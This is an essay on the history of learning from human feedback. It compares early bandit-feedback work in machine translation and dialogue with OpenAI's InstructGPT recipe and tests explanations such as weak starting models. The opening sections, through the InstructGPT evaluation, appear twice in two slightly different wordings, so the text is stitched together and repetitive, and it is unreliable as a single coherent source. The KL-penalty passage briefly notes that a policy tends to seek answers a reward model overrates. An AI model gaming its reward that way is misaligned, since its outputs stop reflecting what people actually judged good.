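# Why early feedback learning in translation and dialogue did not become the method behind AI assistants

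## Two lines of work on learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a way of training a computer system on people's judgments of its output. In ordinary supervised training, someone writes the correct answer and the system learns to imitate it. With feedback, the system produces an answer, a person judges it, and training makes answers that people judge to be good more likely. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and developers of language models still use it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats it as one part of post-training, the stage that follows a model's training on bulk text. Post-training also includes a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

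Researchers in machine translation and dialogue were working on learning from human feedback well before ChatGPT. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, called translation "a natural candidate problem" because a bilingual person can rate a translation much faster than write one, and websites that offer translation can collect ratings from their users for free. Such ratings might also help with languages that have few professional translations. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, saw "great potential" in larger applications.

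The larger applications came from OpenAI, which developed the method behind AI assistants mostly between 2019 and 2022, starting from earlier experiments with video games and simulated robots. Histories of the subject tend to follow that path alone. Lambert's chapter covers game-playing agents, then OpenAI's language models, then ChatGPT, and includes no work on translation. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) follows much the same route in its account of language models. The omission has limited significance, since Lambert says the chapter concentrates on work that led to ChatGPT. Still, another group of researchers had the idea, a suitable task and a working algorithm by 2017, and something kept their work from becoming the standard method.

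### Policies, rewards and bandit feedback

Nguyen and colleagues use a rating box that Facebook placed under translated posts to illustrate the problem. A reader sees the German sentence "Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt" and the English machine translation, "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital", and can rate the translation from one to five stars.

The translation model behind such a box works word by word. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the German sentence and the English words so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen words gives the probability of the whole translation. The model can be treated as a decision-maker, or policy, that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given input. The score the reader gives, here the number of stars, is the reward. A score for a single output is an absolute rating, while choosing the better of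 two translations is a pairwise comparison.

The reader's star rating gives the system information only about the translation that the reader saw. This is called bandit feedback, after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler learns only what the chosen lever pays. For a twenty-word sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, Nguyen and colleagues count about 10^94 possible outputs, of which the system tries only one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) calls it unrealistic to expect richer feedback from the users of a chatbot or a commercial translation service.

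The aim of training is to find the policy whose outputs earn the highest reward on average. Write p(y | x; θ) for the probability that a policy with parameters θ gives to output y for input x, and R(x, y) for the reward. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ], with x drawn from the inputs and y drawn from p(y | x; θ)

Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 50% to "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital", 30% to "Violent storm above the capital" and 20% to "Heavy weather over the main city", and that a rater would give them five, four and one stars. The expected reward is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 1, or 3.9 stars. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the worst translation to the best raises the expected reward to 4.3 stars.

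No rater will score every possible translation, so the system cannot do this sum directly. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, gets around the problem with a small piece of calculus. The gradient of J, which is the direction in which to change the parameters, is a sum over all outputs of the reward times the gradient of the output's probability. Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, the sum turns into an average over outputs that the policy itself produces:

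∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log p(y | x; θ) ]

An average can be estimated from samples. The system draws one translation, collects one rating, and changes its parameters to make that translation more probable, in proportion to the rating. It needs no reference translation and no formula for what the rater likes.

All star ratings in the example are positive, so even the one-star translation becomes more likely each time the system draws it. Its probability falls overall only because better translations get larger increases. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from each rating. With a baseline of 3.9, the five-star translation counts as +1.1 and the one-star translation as −2.9, so drawing the one-star translation now makes it less likely. The average direction of the updates stays the same, but the estimates become far less noisy. Plain REINFORCE gives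 very noisy estimates when there are so many possible outputs, so Nguyen and colleagues trained a second neural network to supply the baseline.

The starting model is the policy before any training on feedback; in translation, it is normally a system already trained on human translations. Exploration means producing varied outputs, so that feedback covers more than the model's current first choice. If Facebook's system always showed its top-ranked translation of the thunderstorm sentence, users could never rate the second-ranked one. Offline learning means training on a fixed log of past outputs and feedback, without collecting more.

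Much of the early work on text used simulated feedback, a reward computed from a reference answer instead of a human judgment. In translation the reward was usually BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 based on the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. If the reference is "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital", the mistaken translation "Heavy thunderstorm over the village" scores well because it shares four words in a row with the reference. "Violent storm above the capital" is a good translation but scores badly because it shares only the last two words. Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues make the general point in their 2023 survey, *Bridging the Gap*, that such scores overlook paraphrase and differences of style.

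Nguyen and colleagues simulated ratings with BLEU scores for single sentences, adding noise in some experiments to imitate real raters. Without the noise, one pass through the German–English training sentences raised the average score by 2.8 points from 38.3. This showed that a translation system could learn from one number per sentence. But every reward was computed from a human translation of the sentence, the expense that ratings were meant to avoid, and the result left open whether people would give ratings good enough to learn from.

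### The assistant recipe

OpenAI's method adds several stages around this core. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the InstructGPT models, is the standard description. The method pretrains a general language model, fine-tunes it on demonstrations, trains a reward model on human comparisons, and then optimises the fine-tuned model against that reward model.

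Ouyang and colleagues started with GPT-3, which OpenAI had already pretrained to predict the next word in a huge collection of internet text, and used versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Such a model has learned a great deal from its training text but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. When given an instruction to write a story in French about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced more story instructions. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch, because the model is trained to match the statistics of text and the user wants something else. Often nobody can write the user's goal as a formula, and the paper gives the example of a request for something funny.

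OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates had to pass a screening test that measured, among other things, how often their rankings matched the researchers' own. OpenAI trained those who passed, gave them detailed written instructions, and let them ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

The contractors first wrote demonstrations, which were good answers to prompts. They also wrote most of the prompts, because users of the plain GPT-3 rarely typed instructions. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 training prompts, only 1,430 of them from customers. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on such answers and released an early version online for testing in early 2021. Customers then began to type instructions into it, and OpenAI collected those prompts, with the customers' knowledge, for the later stages.

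Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine answers from OpenAI's models. Four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so even if every prompt had only four answers, the rankings would contain almost 200,000 pairwise comparisons before ties were removed. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which learns from human judgments and can score outputs no person has rated. Translation researchers call this a reward estimator, and Kreutzer and colleagues had trained one in 2018 on ratings of 800 translations.

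The training rule for the reward model is simple. Let r(x, y) be its score for answer y to prompt x. For each pair with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts the difference between two answers' scores into the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring one. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training reduces the loss by widening the gap where labellers agree and keeping it narrow where they disagree. Because the loss depends only on differences between scores, the zero point is arbitrary, and the team set it so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

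In the last stage, the fine-tuned model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a policy-gradient algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses the scores to adjust the fine-tuned model. PPO is a descendant of REINFORCE that limits how much a single update can change the model. Ouyang and colleagues describe the set-up as a "bandit environment", in which each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one reward. Formally, this is the translation problem of 2017. The practical difference is that the reward model rates the answers, so training ran through 256,000 episodes on some 31,000 customer prompts, with roughly eight fresh answers to each prompt, without anyone having to read them.

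A reward model makes mistakes, and a policy trained against it will tend to find the answers that it overrates. The recipe therefore includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the starting model. If p₀ is the starting model, here the one fine-tuned on demonstrations, the objective becomes

E[ r(x, y) − β · log( p(y | x; θ) / p₀(y | x) ) ]

The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, and the penalty is named after it. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. With OpenAI's value of 0.02, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the starting model loses about 0.05 points of reward. The team also mixed in some ordinary pretraining on internet text to stop the model from getting worse at tasks the feedback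 did not cover. "InstructGPT" normally means the version trained with this mix.

### What InstructGPT cost and achieved

The feedback stages used little computing power compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues measure it in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work for a machine that does 10^15 operations per second. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Fine-tuning it on demonstrations took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining figure. These numbers leave out contractors' wages and trial runs, but according to the paper, the total cost including both was still a fraction of GPT-3's. The work was a small addition for a company that already owned GPT-3, though not necessarily a small project in absolute terms.

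In the main evaluation, labellers compared answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 in 85% of cases, and still preferred it in 71% when GPT-3's prompt opened with worked examples of instructions and answers, which improve its performance. Labellers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Labellers who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so the results did not merely reflect the tastes of the original forty labellers.

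At the largest size, InstructGPT beat the model trained on demonstrations alone 73.4% of the time. This is the most relevant result for judging what feedback contributed, because both models start from the same GPT-3 and differ only in the later stages of training. But the switch from demonstrations to comparisons was not the only cause of the difference. Customers wrote about a tenth of the prompts behind the demonstrations, four fifths of those behind the reward model and all of those used in the reinforcement learning. The test prompts also came from customers, so the feedback-trained model had met many more requests of the kind on which labellers judged it. I think feedback helped a lot, but 73.4% overstates how much of that help came from using comparisons.

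## Two lines of work on learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a computer system on people's judgments of its output. In ordinary supervised training, someone writes the correct answer and the system learns to imitate it. With feedback, the system produces its own answer, a person judges it, and training makes the answers people favor more likely. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, the assistant OpenAI released in November 2022, and developers of language models still use it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats it as one part of post-training, the stage that follows a model's long training on bulk text. Post-training also includes a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

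Researchers in machine translation and dialogue were working on learning from human feedback well before ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) called translation "a natural candidate problem" for this approach, because a bilingual person can rate a translation much faster than write one, and websites that offer translation can collect ratings from their users for free. Cheap ratings might also make it possible to translate languages that existing systems had ignored. A year later, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) described "great potential" in larger applications.

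The larger applications came from OpenAI, which developed the method behind AI assistants mostly between 2019 and 2022, building on earlier experiments with video games and simulated robots. Histories of the subject tend to cover only this path. The historical chapter in Lambert goes from game-playing agents to OpenAI's language models to ChatGPT and names no work on translation. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) takes much the same route in its account of language models. The chapter's omission of translation proves little by itself, since the chapter explicitly focuses on work that led to ChatGPT. Still, by 2017 a group of researchers had the idea, a suitable task and a working algorithm, and something kept their work from becoming the standard method.

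### Policies, rewards and bandit feedback

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rating box from Facebook. A reader sees the German sentence "Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt" and the machine translation, "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital", and can rate the translation from one to five stars.

The translation model behind such a box assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the German sentence and the English words so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a translation gives the probability of the whole translation. Seen as a decision-maker, the model is a policy, which means that it assigns a probability to every possible output for a given input. The star rating is the reward. It is an absolute rating because it scores a single output. If the reader instead picked the better of two translations, that would be a pairwise comparison.

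A star rating applies only to the translation the reader saw. Such a judgment on a single output is called bandit feedback, after slot machines, where a gambler learns only what the chosen lever pays. For a twenty-word sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, Nguyen and colleagues count about 10^94 possible outputs, and the system tries only one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) calls it unrealistic to expect richer feedback from the users of a chatbot or a commercial translation service.

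The aim of training is to find the policy whose outputs earn the highest reward on average. Write p(y | x; θ) for the probability that a policy with parameters θ gives to output y for input x, and R(x, y) for the reward. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ], with x drawn from the inputs and y drawn from p(y | x; θ)

Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 50% to "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital", 30% to "Violent storm above the capital" and 20% to "Heavy weather over the main city", and that a rater would give them five, four and one stars. The expected reward is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 1, or 3.9 stars. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the worst translation to the best raises it to 4.3.

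No rater will score every possible translation, so the system cannot do this sum directly. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, gets around the problem with a small piece of calculus. The gradient of J, which is the direction in which to change the parameters, is a sum over all outputs of the reward times the gradient of the output's probability. Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, the sum turns into an average over outputs that the policy itself produces:

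∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log p(y | x; θ) ]

The system can estimate an average from samples. It draws one translation, collects one rating, and changes its parameters to make that translation more probable, in proportion to the rating. It needs no reference translation and no formula for what the rater likes.

All star ratings in the example are positive, so even the one-star translation gets an upward push whenever the system samples it, and its probability falls only because better translations get larger pushes. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward. With a baseline of 3.9, the five-star translation counts as +1.1 and the one-star translation as −2.9, which pushes it down. Subtracting the baseline makes the estimates less noisy without changing their average direction. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second neural network to supply the baseline,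 because plain REINFORCE gives very noisy estimates when there are so many possible outputs.

The starting model is the policy before any training on feedback. In translation, it is normally a system already trained on human translations. Exploration means producing varied outputs, so that feedback covers more than the model's current first choice. If Facebook's system always displayed its top-ranked translation of the thunderstorm sentence, it would never receive a rating for the second-ranked one. Offline learning means training only on a fixed log of past outputs and their feedback.

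Much of the early work on text used simulated feedback, a reward computed from a reference answer instead of a human judgment. In translation, the reward was usually BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 based on the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. If the reference is "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital", the mistaken translation "Heavy thunderstorm over the village" scores well because it shares four words in a row. "Violent storm above the capital" is a good translation but scores badly because it shares only the last two words. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, points out more generally that such scores often overlook paraphrase and differences of style.

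Nguyen and colleagues used BLEU for single sentences as their simulated rating, and in some experiments they distorted it to imitate real raters. Without the distortions, one pass through the German–English training sentences raised the average sentence score by 2.8 points, from 38.3 to 41.1, and the score on unseen test material rose by 1.8 points. But every reward in the experiment depended on a human translation of the sentence, an expense that ratings might one day save. The gain showed that a translation system could learn from one number per sentence, but not whether people would supply numbers good enough to learn from.

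### The assistant recipe

OpenAI's method adds several stages around this core. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the InstructGPT family of models, is the standard description of the method. The stages are pretraining a general language model, fine-tuning it on demonstrations, training a reward model on human comparisons, and then optimising the fine-tuned model against that reward model.

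Ouyang and colleagues began with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had already pretrained to predict the next word in a huge collection of internet text. They used versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Such a model has learned a great deal but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. When instructed to write a story in French about a time-travelling frog, for example, GPT-3 produced more story instructions. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch, because the model is trained to match the statistics of text while the user wants something else, which often nobody can write down as a formula. The paper's example is a request for something funny.

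OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to provide human feedback. Candidates had to pass a screening test that measured, among other things, how often their rankings matched the researchers'. Those who passed went through onboarding, received detailed written instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

The contractors' work included writing demonstrations, or good answers to prompts. They wrote most of the prompts themselves, because users of the plain GPT-3 rarely typed instructions. Customers had supplied only 1,430 of the roughly 13,000 training prompts that the demonstrations covered. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on such answers and released an early version online for testing at the beginning of 2021. Customers then began typing instructions into it, and OpenAI collected those prompts for the later stages after notifying the customers.

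For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine answers from OpenAI's models. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine produces 36, so even at the lower end the rankings contained almost 200,000 comparisons before the team removed ties. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a model trained on human judgments that can score outputs no person has rated. Translation researchers call this a reward estimator, and Kreutzer and colleagues had trained one in 2018 on ratings of 800 translations.

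The training rule for the reward model is simple. Let r(x, y) be its score for answer y to prompt x. For each pair with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts the difference between two answers' scores into a predicted probability that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring one. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when they differ by one point and 95% when they differ by three. Training reduces the loss by making the gap wider the more consistently labellers prefer one answer. Because only differences between scores matter, the zero point is arbitrary, and the team chose it so that the human demonstrations had an average score of zero.

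In the last stage, the fine-tuned model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a policy-gradient algorithm uses the scores to adjust the fine-tuned model. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is a descendant of REINFORCE that limits how much a single update can change the model. Ouyang and colleagues describe the set-up as a "bandit environment", in which each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one reward. This is formally the same as the translation problem of 2017. The practical difference is that the reward model rates the answers, so training does not have to wait for a person. The reward model scored every answer in 256,000 episodes, which covered about 31,000 customer prompts with roughly eight new answers each.

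A reward model makes mistakes, and a policy trained against it will tend to find the answers that it overrates. The recipe therefore includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the starting model. If p₀ is the starting model, here the one fine-tuned on demonstrations, the objective becomes

E[ r(x, y) − β · log( p(y | x; θ) / p₀(y | x) ) ]

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and the penalty is named after it. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. With OpenAI's value of 0.02, an answer that is now ten times as probable as under the starting model loses about 0.05 points of reward. The team also mixed in some ordinary pretraining on internet text to stop the model from getting worse at tasks that the feedback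 did not cover. "InstructGPT" normally means the version trained with this added text.

### What InstructGPT cost and achieved

The feedback stages used little computing power compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues measure it in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work by a machine that does 10^15 operations per second. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Fine-tuning it on demonstrations took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining figure. These figures exclude data collection and trial runs, but even with both included, the total was a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost. It was a small addition for a company that already owned GPT-3, though not a small project in itself.

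In the main evaluation, labellers compared answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 85% of the time. A carefully written opening that gets GPT-3 to follow instructions improves its answers, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT's 71% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A separate group of labellers who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so InstructGPT had not merely been fitted to the tastes of the original forty.

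To isolate what feedback contributed, InstructGPT should be compared with the model trained on demonstrations alone, which it beat 73.4% of the time at the largest size. Both start from the same GPT-3, so the difference comes from the later stages of training, but not purely from the switch to comparisons. Customers wrote about a tenth of the prompts behind the demonstrations, four fifths of those behind the reward model and all of those used in the reinforcement learning. They also wrote the test prompts, so the feedback-trained model was trained on many more requests of the kind on which labellers judged it. Feedback clearly helped, but 73.4% probably overstates how much of the improvement came from using comparisons.

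The gains were also uneven. Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts made the model worse at several standard language tasks, and the extra pretraining only partly reversed the decline. InstructGPT still trailed plain GPT-3 on some tasks, including French-to-English translation.

### The two lines side by side

The main works, year by year, with translation, dialogue and neighbouring academic work first and the line that led to assistants second:

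- 2016: Bahdanau and colleagues, *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*; Sokolov and colleagues on bandit structured prediction; Li and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*.
- 2017: Nguyen and colleagues; Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*; Li and colleagues again, on dialogue. From OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano and colleagues.
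- 2018: Kreutzer and colleagues, and a companion study of translations in online shopping; Lawrence and Riezler on semantic parsing. From the second line, Ibarz and colleagues, and Leike and colleagues.
- 2019: Jaques and colleagues at MIT, and Hancock and colleagues, both on dialogue; Böhm and colleagues on summarisation. From OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.
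- 2020: *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*. From OpenAI, GPT-3, and Stiennon and colleagues on summarisation.
- 2021: Shi and colleagues on dialogue. From OpenAI, the first InstructGPT models, WebGPT, and Wu and colleagues, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*; from Anthropic, Askell and colleagues.
- 2022: Xu and colleagues on dialogue. From OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues, then ChatGPT; from Anthropic, Bai and colleagues; from DeepMind, Glaese and colleagues.

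The two groups knew of each other, so ignorance explains little of why the early work on translation and dialogue did not become the method behind AI assistants. In 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues cited Christiano's work and explained that they, by contrast, learned from a log without going back to the raters. The 2020 paper on offline learning discusses OpenAI's experiments on summaries and language models. Ouyang and colleagues cite the papers on translation and dialogue as an influence on the summarisation work that InstructGPT extended.

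### How to test an explanation

Several other explanations are possible. The models may have been too weak or too narrow, the ratings too unreliable, or the logs too poor to learn from. Companies may have feared that users would mislead the system. Universities may have lacked money and machines, or the whole field may have been too attached to automatic scores. These explanations are all plausible but hard to separate, because the two lines differed in nearly all these respects at once. InstructGPT started from a far larger model than any translation paper of 2017, and it also used paid and screened raters, rankings, demonstrations, fresh outputs and a much wider range of tasks. Anyone looking back from ChatGPT can pick one of these differences and call it the cause, but three questions help to narrow the choice.

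An obstacle that was still present when the recipe succeeded cannot have been decisive in that form. For example, OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, and most comparisons in the training data were judged by only one person each. Some disagreement was therefore tolerable, so an explanation based on unreliable ratings has to claim something more specific, for instance that ratings of translations were much less reliable than these. Showing that the recipe removed an obstacle is weaker evidence for an explanation than showing that the obstacle remained is against it, because the recipe removed many possible obstacles at the same time.

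Finding out whether changing that factor alone changes the results requires an experiment that holds the rest fixed, and such experiments are scarce. InstructGPT's win over the demonstrations-only model comes close, but as the origin of the prompts shows, even a comparison within one paper can vary two things at once. Comparisons between papers are worse. Fernandes and colleagues note that studies usually differ in the quality of the original model and in how they collect feedback, which makes it hard to rank the methods.

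One way to test a proposed obstacle is to check whether anyone failed without it or succeeded despite it. A well-funded group that tried feedback and got nowhere would count against lack of money as a sufficient explanation. Success with a small model would count against the view that only large ones can learn from feedback. But a gain of one BLEU point on lectures and a model that follows almost any written instruction are both successes of learning from human feedback, and an obstacle that did not prevent the BLEU gain may well have prevented the instruction-following model.

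## The models being trained were too weak or too narrow

A policy-gradient method can reinforce an output only after the model has produced it. Early feedback learning may have had modest results because the starting models of 2017 rarely produced anything much better than their usual output. Feedback may then have become powerful once OpenAI had models that did.

Suppose a translation model gives the best translation of a ten-word sentence a probability of 1 in 10,000. On average, it must translate the sentence 10,000 times for a rater to see that version once, and after 10,000 attempts there is still a 37% chance that it has not come up. Real projects used far fewer outputs. Kreutzer and colleagues had 800 rated translations in total, and InstructGPT's training used about eight answers per prompt.

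A somewhat better model mostly avoids the problem, because small improvements on each word multiply across the sentence. If the model gives each of the ten right words a probability of 40%, the probability of the whole translation is about 1 in 10,000. At 80% per word, it is about 1 in 9.

Rare outputs also get smaller updates. A translation model gives every word in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. If word i has probability pᵢ and earns reward rᵢ, the average push that REINFORCE gives to its score is proportional to

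pᵢ × (rᵢ − R̄), where R̄ is the expected reward

Suppose the right next word has a probability of 2% and earns a reward of 2. The model's most likely word has a probability of 50% and earns 1, other plausible words share 28% and also earn 1, and the remaining 20% goes to words that earn nothing. The expected reward is 0.82. The right word gets an average push of about 0.02 and the most likely word gets 0.09, so training at first moves the model towards the wrong word, even though the right one earns twice as much. The right word gets the larger push only after the words that earn nothing have lost most of their probability.

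In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) tried the extreme case, using plain REINFORCE to train models that started with random parameters. On headline writing, translation and image captioning, this did not converge in a reasonable time. An untrained model was in effect choosing among about 10,000 words at every step, while a good language model trained on one of their datasets was choosing among about 50. They therefore trained on human-written text first, then applied REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence and gradually extended it to the whole sentence. This raised the translation score from 17.7 to 20.7 BLEU.

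*RL in NMT* (2020), a StatNLP Heidelberg blog post by Julia Kreutzer, reports that nobody had solved training from scratch on rewards by January 2020. But translation researchers and OpenAI both started with models that had already learned from human text. The failure from scratch therefore shows only that a model needs some starting ability, and leaves open whether ordinary translation models had enough.

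### Could rewards improve a translation model?

Choshen, Fox and colleagues argued in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) that rewards could help only where the model was already nearly right. They first simulated single word choices, using 1,000 sets of scores that a trained translation model had given to a vocabulary of 30,715 words and word fragments. They assigned a reward of 2 to one target word, 1 to the words that initially scored in the top ten, and 0 to the rest. Then they ran REINFORCE.

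The target became the most likely word within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. Targets that started below fourth place barely gained any probability even after a million steps, roughly the amount of training the researchers estimated real systems received. These conditions were generous, since the reward contained no noise and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was about a thousand times the usual value.

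In the real system that Choshen and colleagues examined, the right word already ranked first in about two thirds of contexts. In the remaining third, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. The simulations would matter little if the right word had usually ranked second in those cases.

Their experiment with a full German–English system weakened the case for feedback more. Training with BLEU as the reward raised the score on news articles from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every translation, regardless of quality, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

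A constant reward contains no information about quality, but it can still change the model. The model mostly samples words that already have a high probability, and training raises the probability of each sampled word, so the probabilities become more concentrated on those words. Choshen and colleagues called this the peakiness effect and suspected that it accounted for some of the gains that other researchers had credited to rewards. If so, better human ratings would not have helped much, since the model was hardly using them.

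Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, thought the test had been unfair because the model had little left to learn from the rewards. They compared two German–English models. One had already trained on the TED talks that they used for the reward training, while the other had trained on different material and was new to the talks. All the rewards were simulated with BLEU. The scores on unseen talks were as follows:

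| Training after the starting model | Model that knew the talks | Model new to the talks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, plain REINFORCE | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, best REINFORCE variant | 34.51 | 24.86 |
| BLEU reward, five samples per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Human translations of the talks | – | 29.38 |

All the gains were small for the model already trained on the talks, which makes it hard to tell a useful reward from a useless one. The model that had not been trained on them improved about half as much with rewards as with human translations. The method with five samples achieved three quarters of the improvement from human translations, but with real users it would require five ratings for every sentence. The constant reward concentrated this second model's probabilities more than any other method did but left its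 score unchanged, so that concentration cannot explain the gains.

This fits an earlier result in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017). Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler used simulated ratings to adapt a translation system to a new kind of text, improving it by up to 5.89 BLEU points.

I would therefore reject the claim that rewards did nothing, but I would keep the claim that the starting model has to be close. Even the model that scored 20 on the talks was a working translation system. With plain REINFORCE, it did worse when Kiegeland and Kreutzer made its samples more varied and better when they made them less varied. They put this down to the new material being different from what the model was trained on. When a model's predictions are uncertain, extra variety seems to produce mostly worse translations.

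### OpenAI's first attempt with language models

The best evidence that weak models held feedback learning back comes from OpenAI, where much else stayed the same. Paul Christiano worked on learning from human feedback there from 2017 and later described the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). After a first project succeeded, Christiano planned a version with language models for the first half of 2018. In mid-2017, Alec Radford helped build a prototype on LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were then standard for text, but it "didn't look promising enough to scale up".

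In 2018, Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI to fine-tune language models, and the team completed its first project using human feedback in 2019. By then the lab had transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and nearly all later language models. OpenAI had given up on the previous generation of models, but it succeeded with transformers using the same basic idea and some of the same people.

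This is only roughly an experiment. Irving's team was larger, and Christiano says it had to build a lot of infrastructure for working with language models. He gives no results for the prototype, and "not promising enough" could mean anything from complete failure to a small gain. Still, in 2017 OpenAI had money, machines and researchers who believed in feedback, and it did not pursue the idea with the models it had. That counts against the view that early translation researchers lacked only resources or conviction.

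Some of the people involved saw the problem the same way, at least in retrospect. Anthropic has published a conversation among its co-founders, several of whom had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. One says that the models "weren't smart enough" for training on human feedback and calls this "the whole reason" for scaling them up. Another immediately adds that OpenAI's safety team also wanted to forecast progress in AI. Weak models were therefore not the only reason for scaling, but the conversation suggests that the researchers had identified them as an obstacle and were trying to remove it.

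Researchers might have built stronger models sooner. According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and the creator of PPO, has said that "with full hindsight" a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. GPT-3.5 was the family of models behind the original ChatGPT. If he is right, the models were weak partly because nobody yet knew what to build, but there is no way to check his claim.

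### Good at translation, but only at translation

Translation systems do not seem to have been weak, since Facebook was already showing their output to its users. Often, other methods had already made them good, which left little for rewards to improve. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, describes it as difficult to get gains from reinforcement learning over strong systems that used back-translation. In back-translation for a German-to-English system, a second system translates ordinary English text into German, which gives the first system more sentence pairs to learn from.

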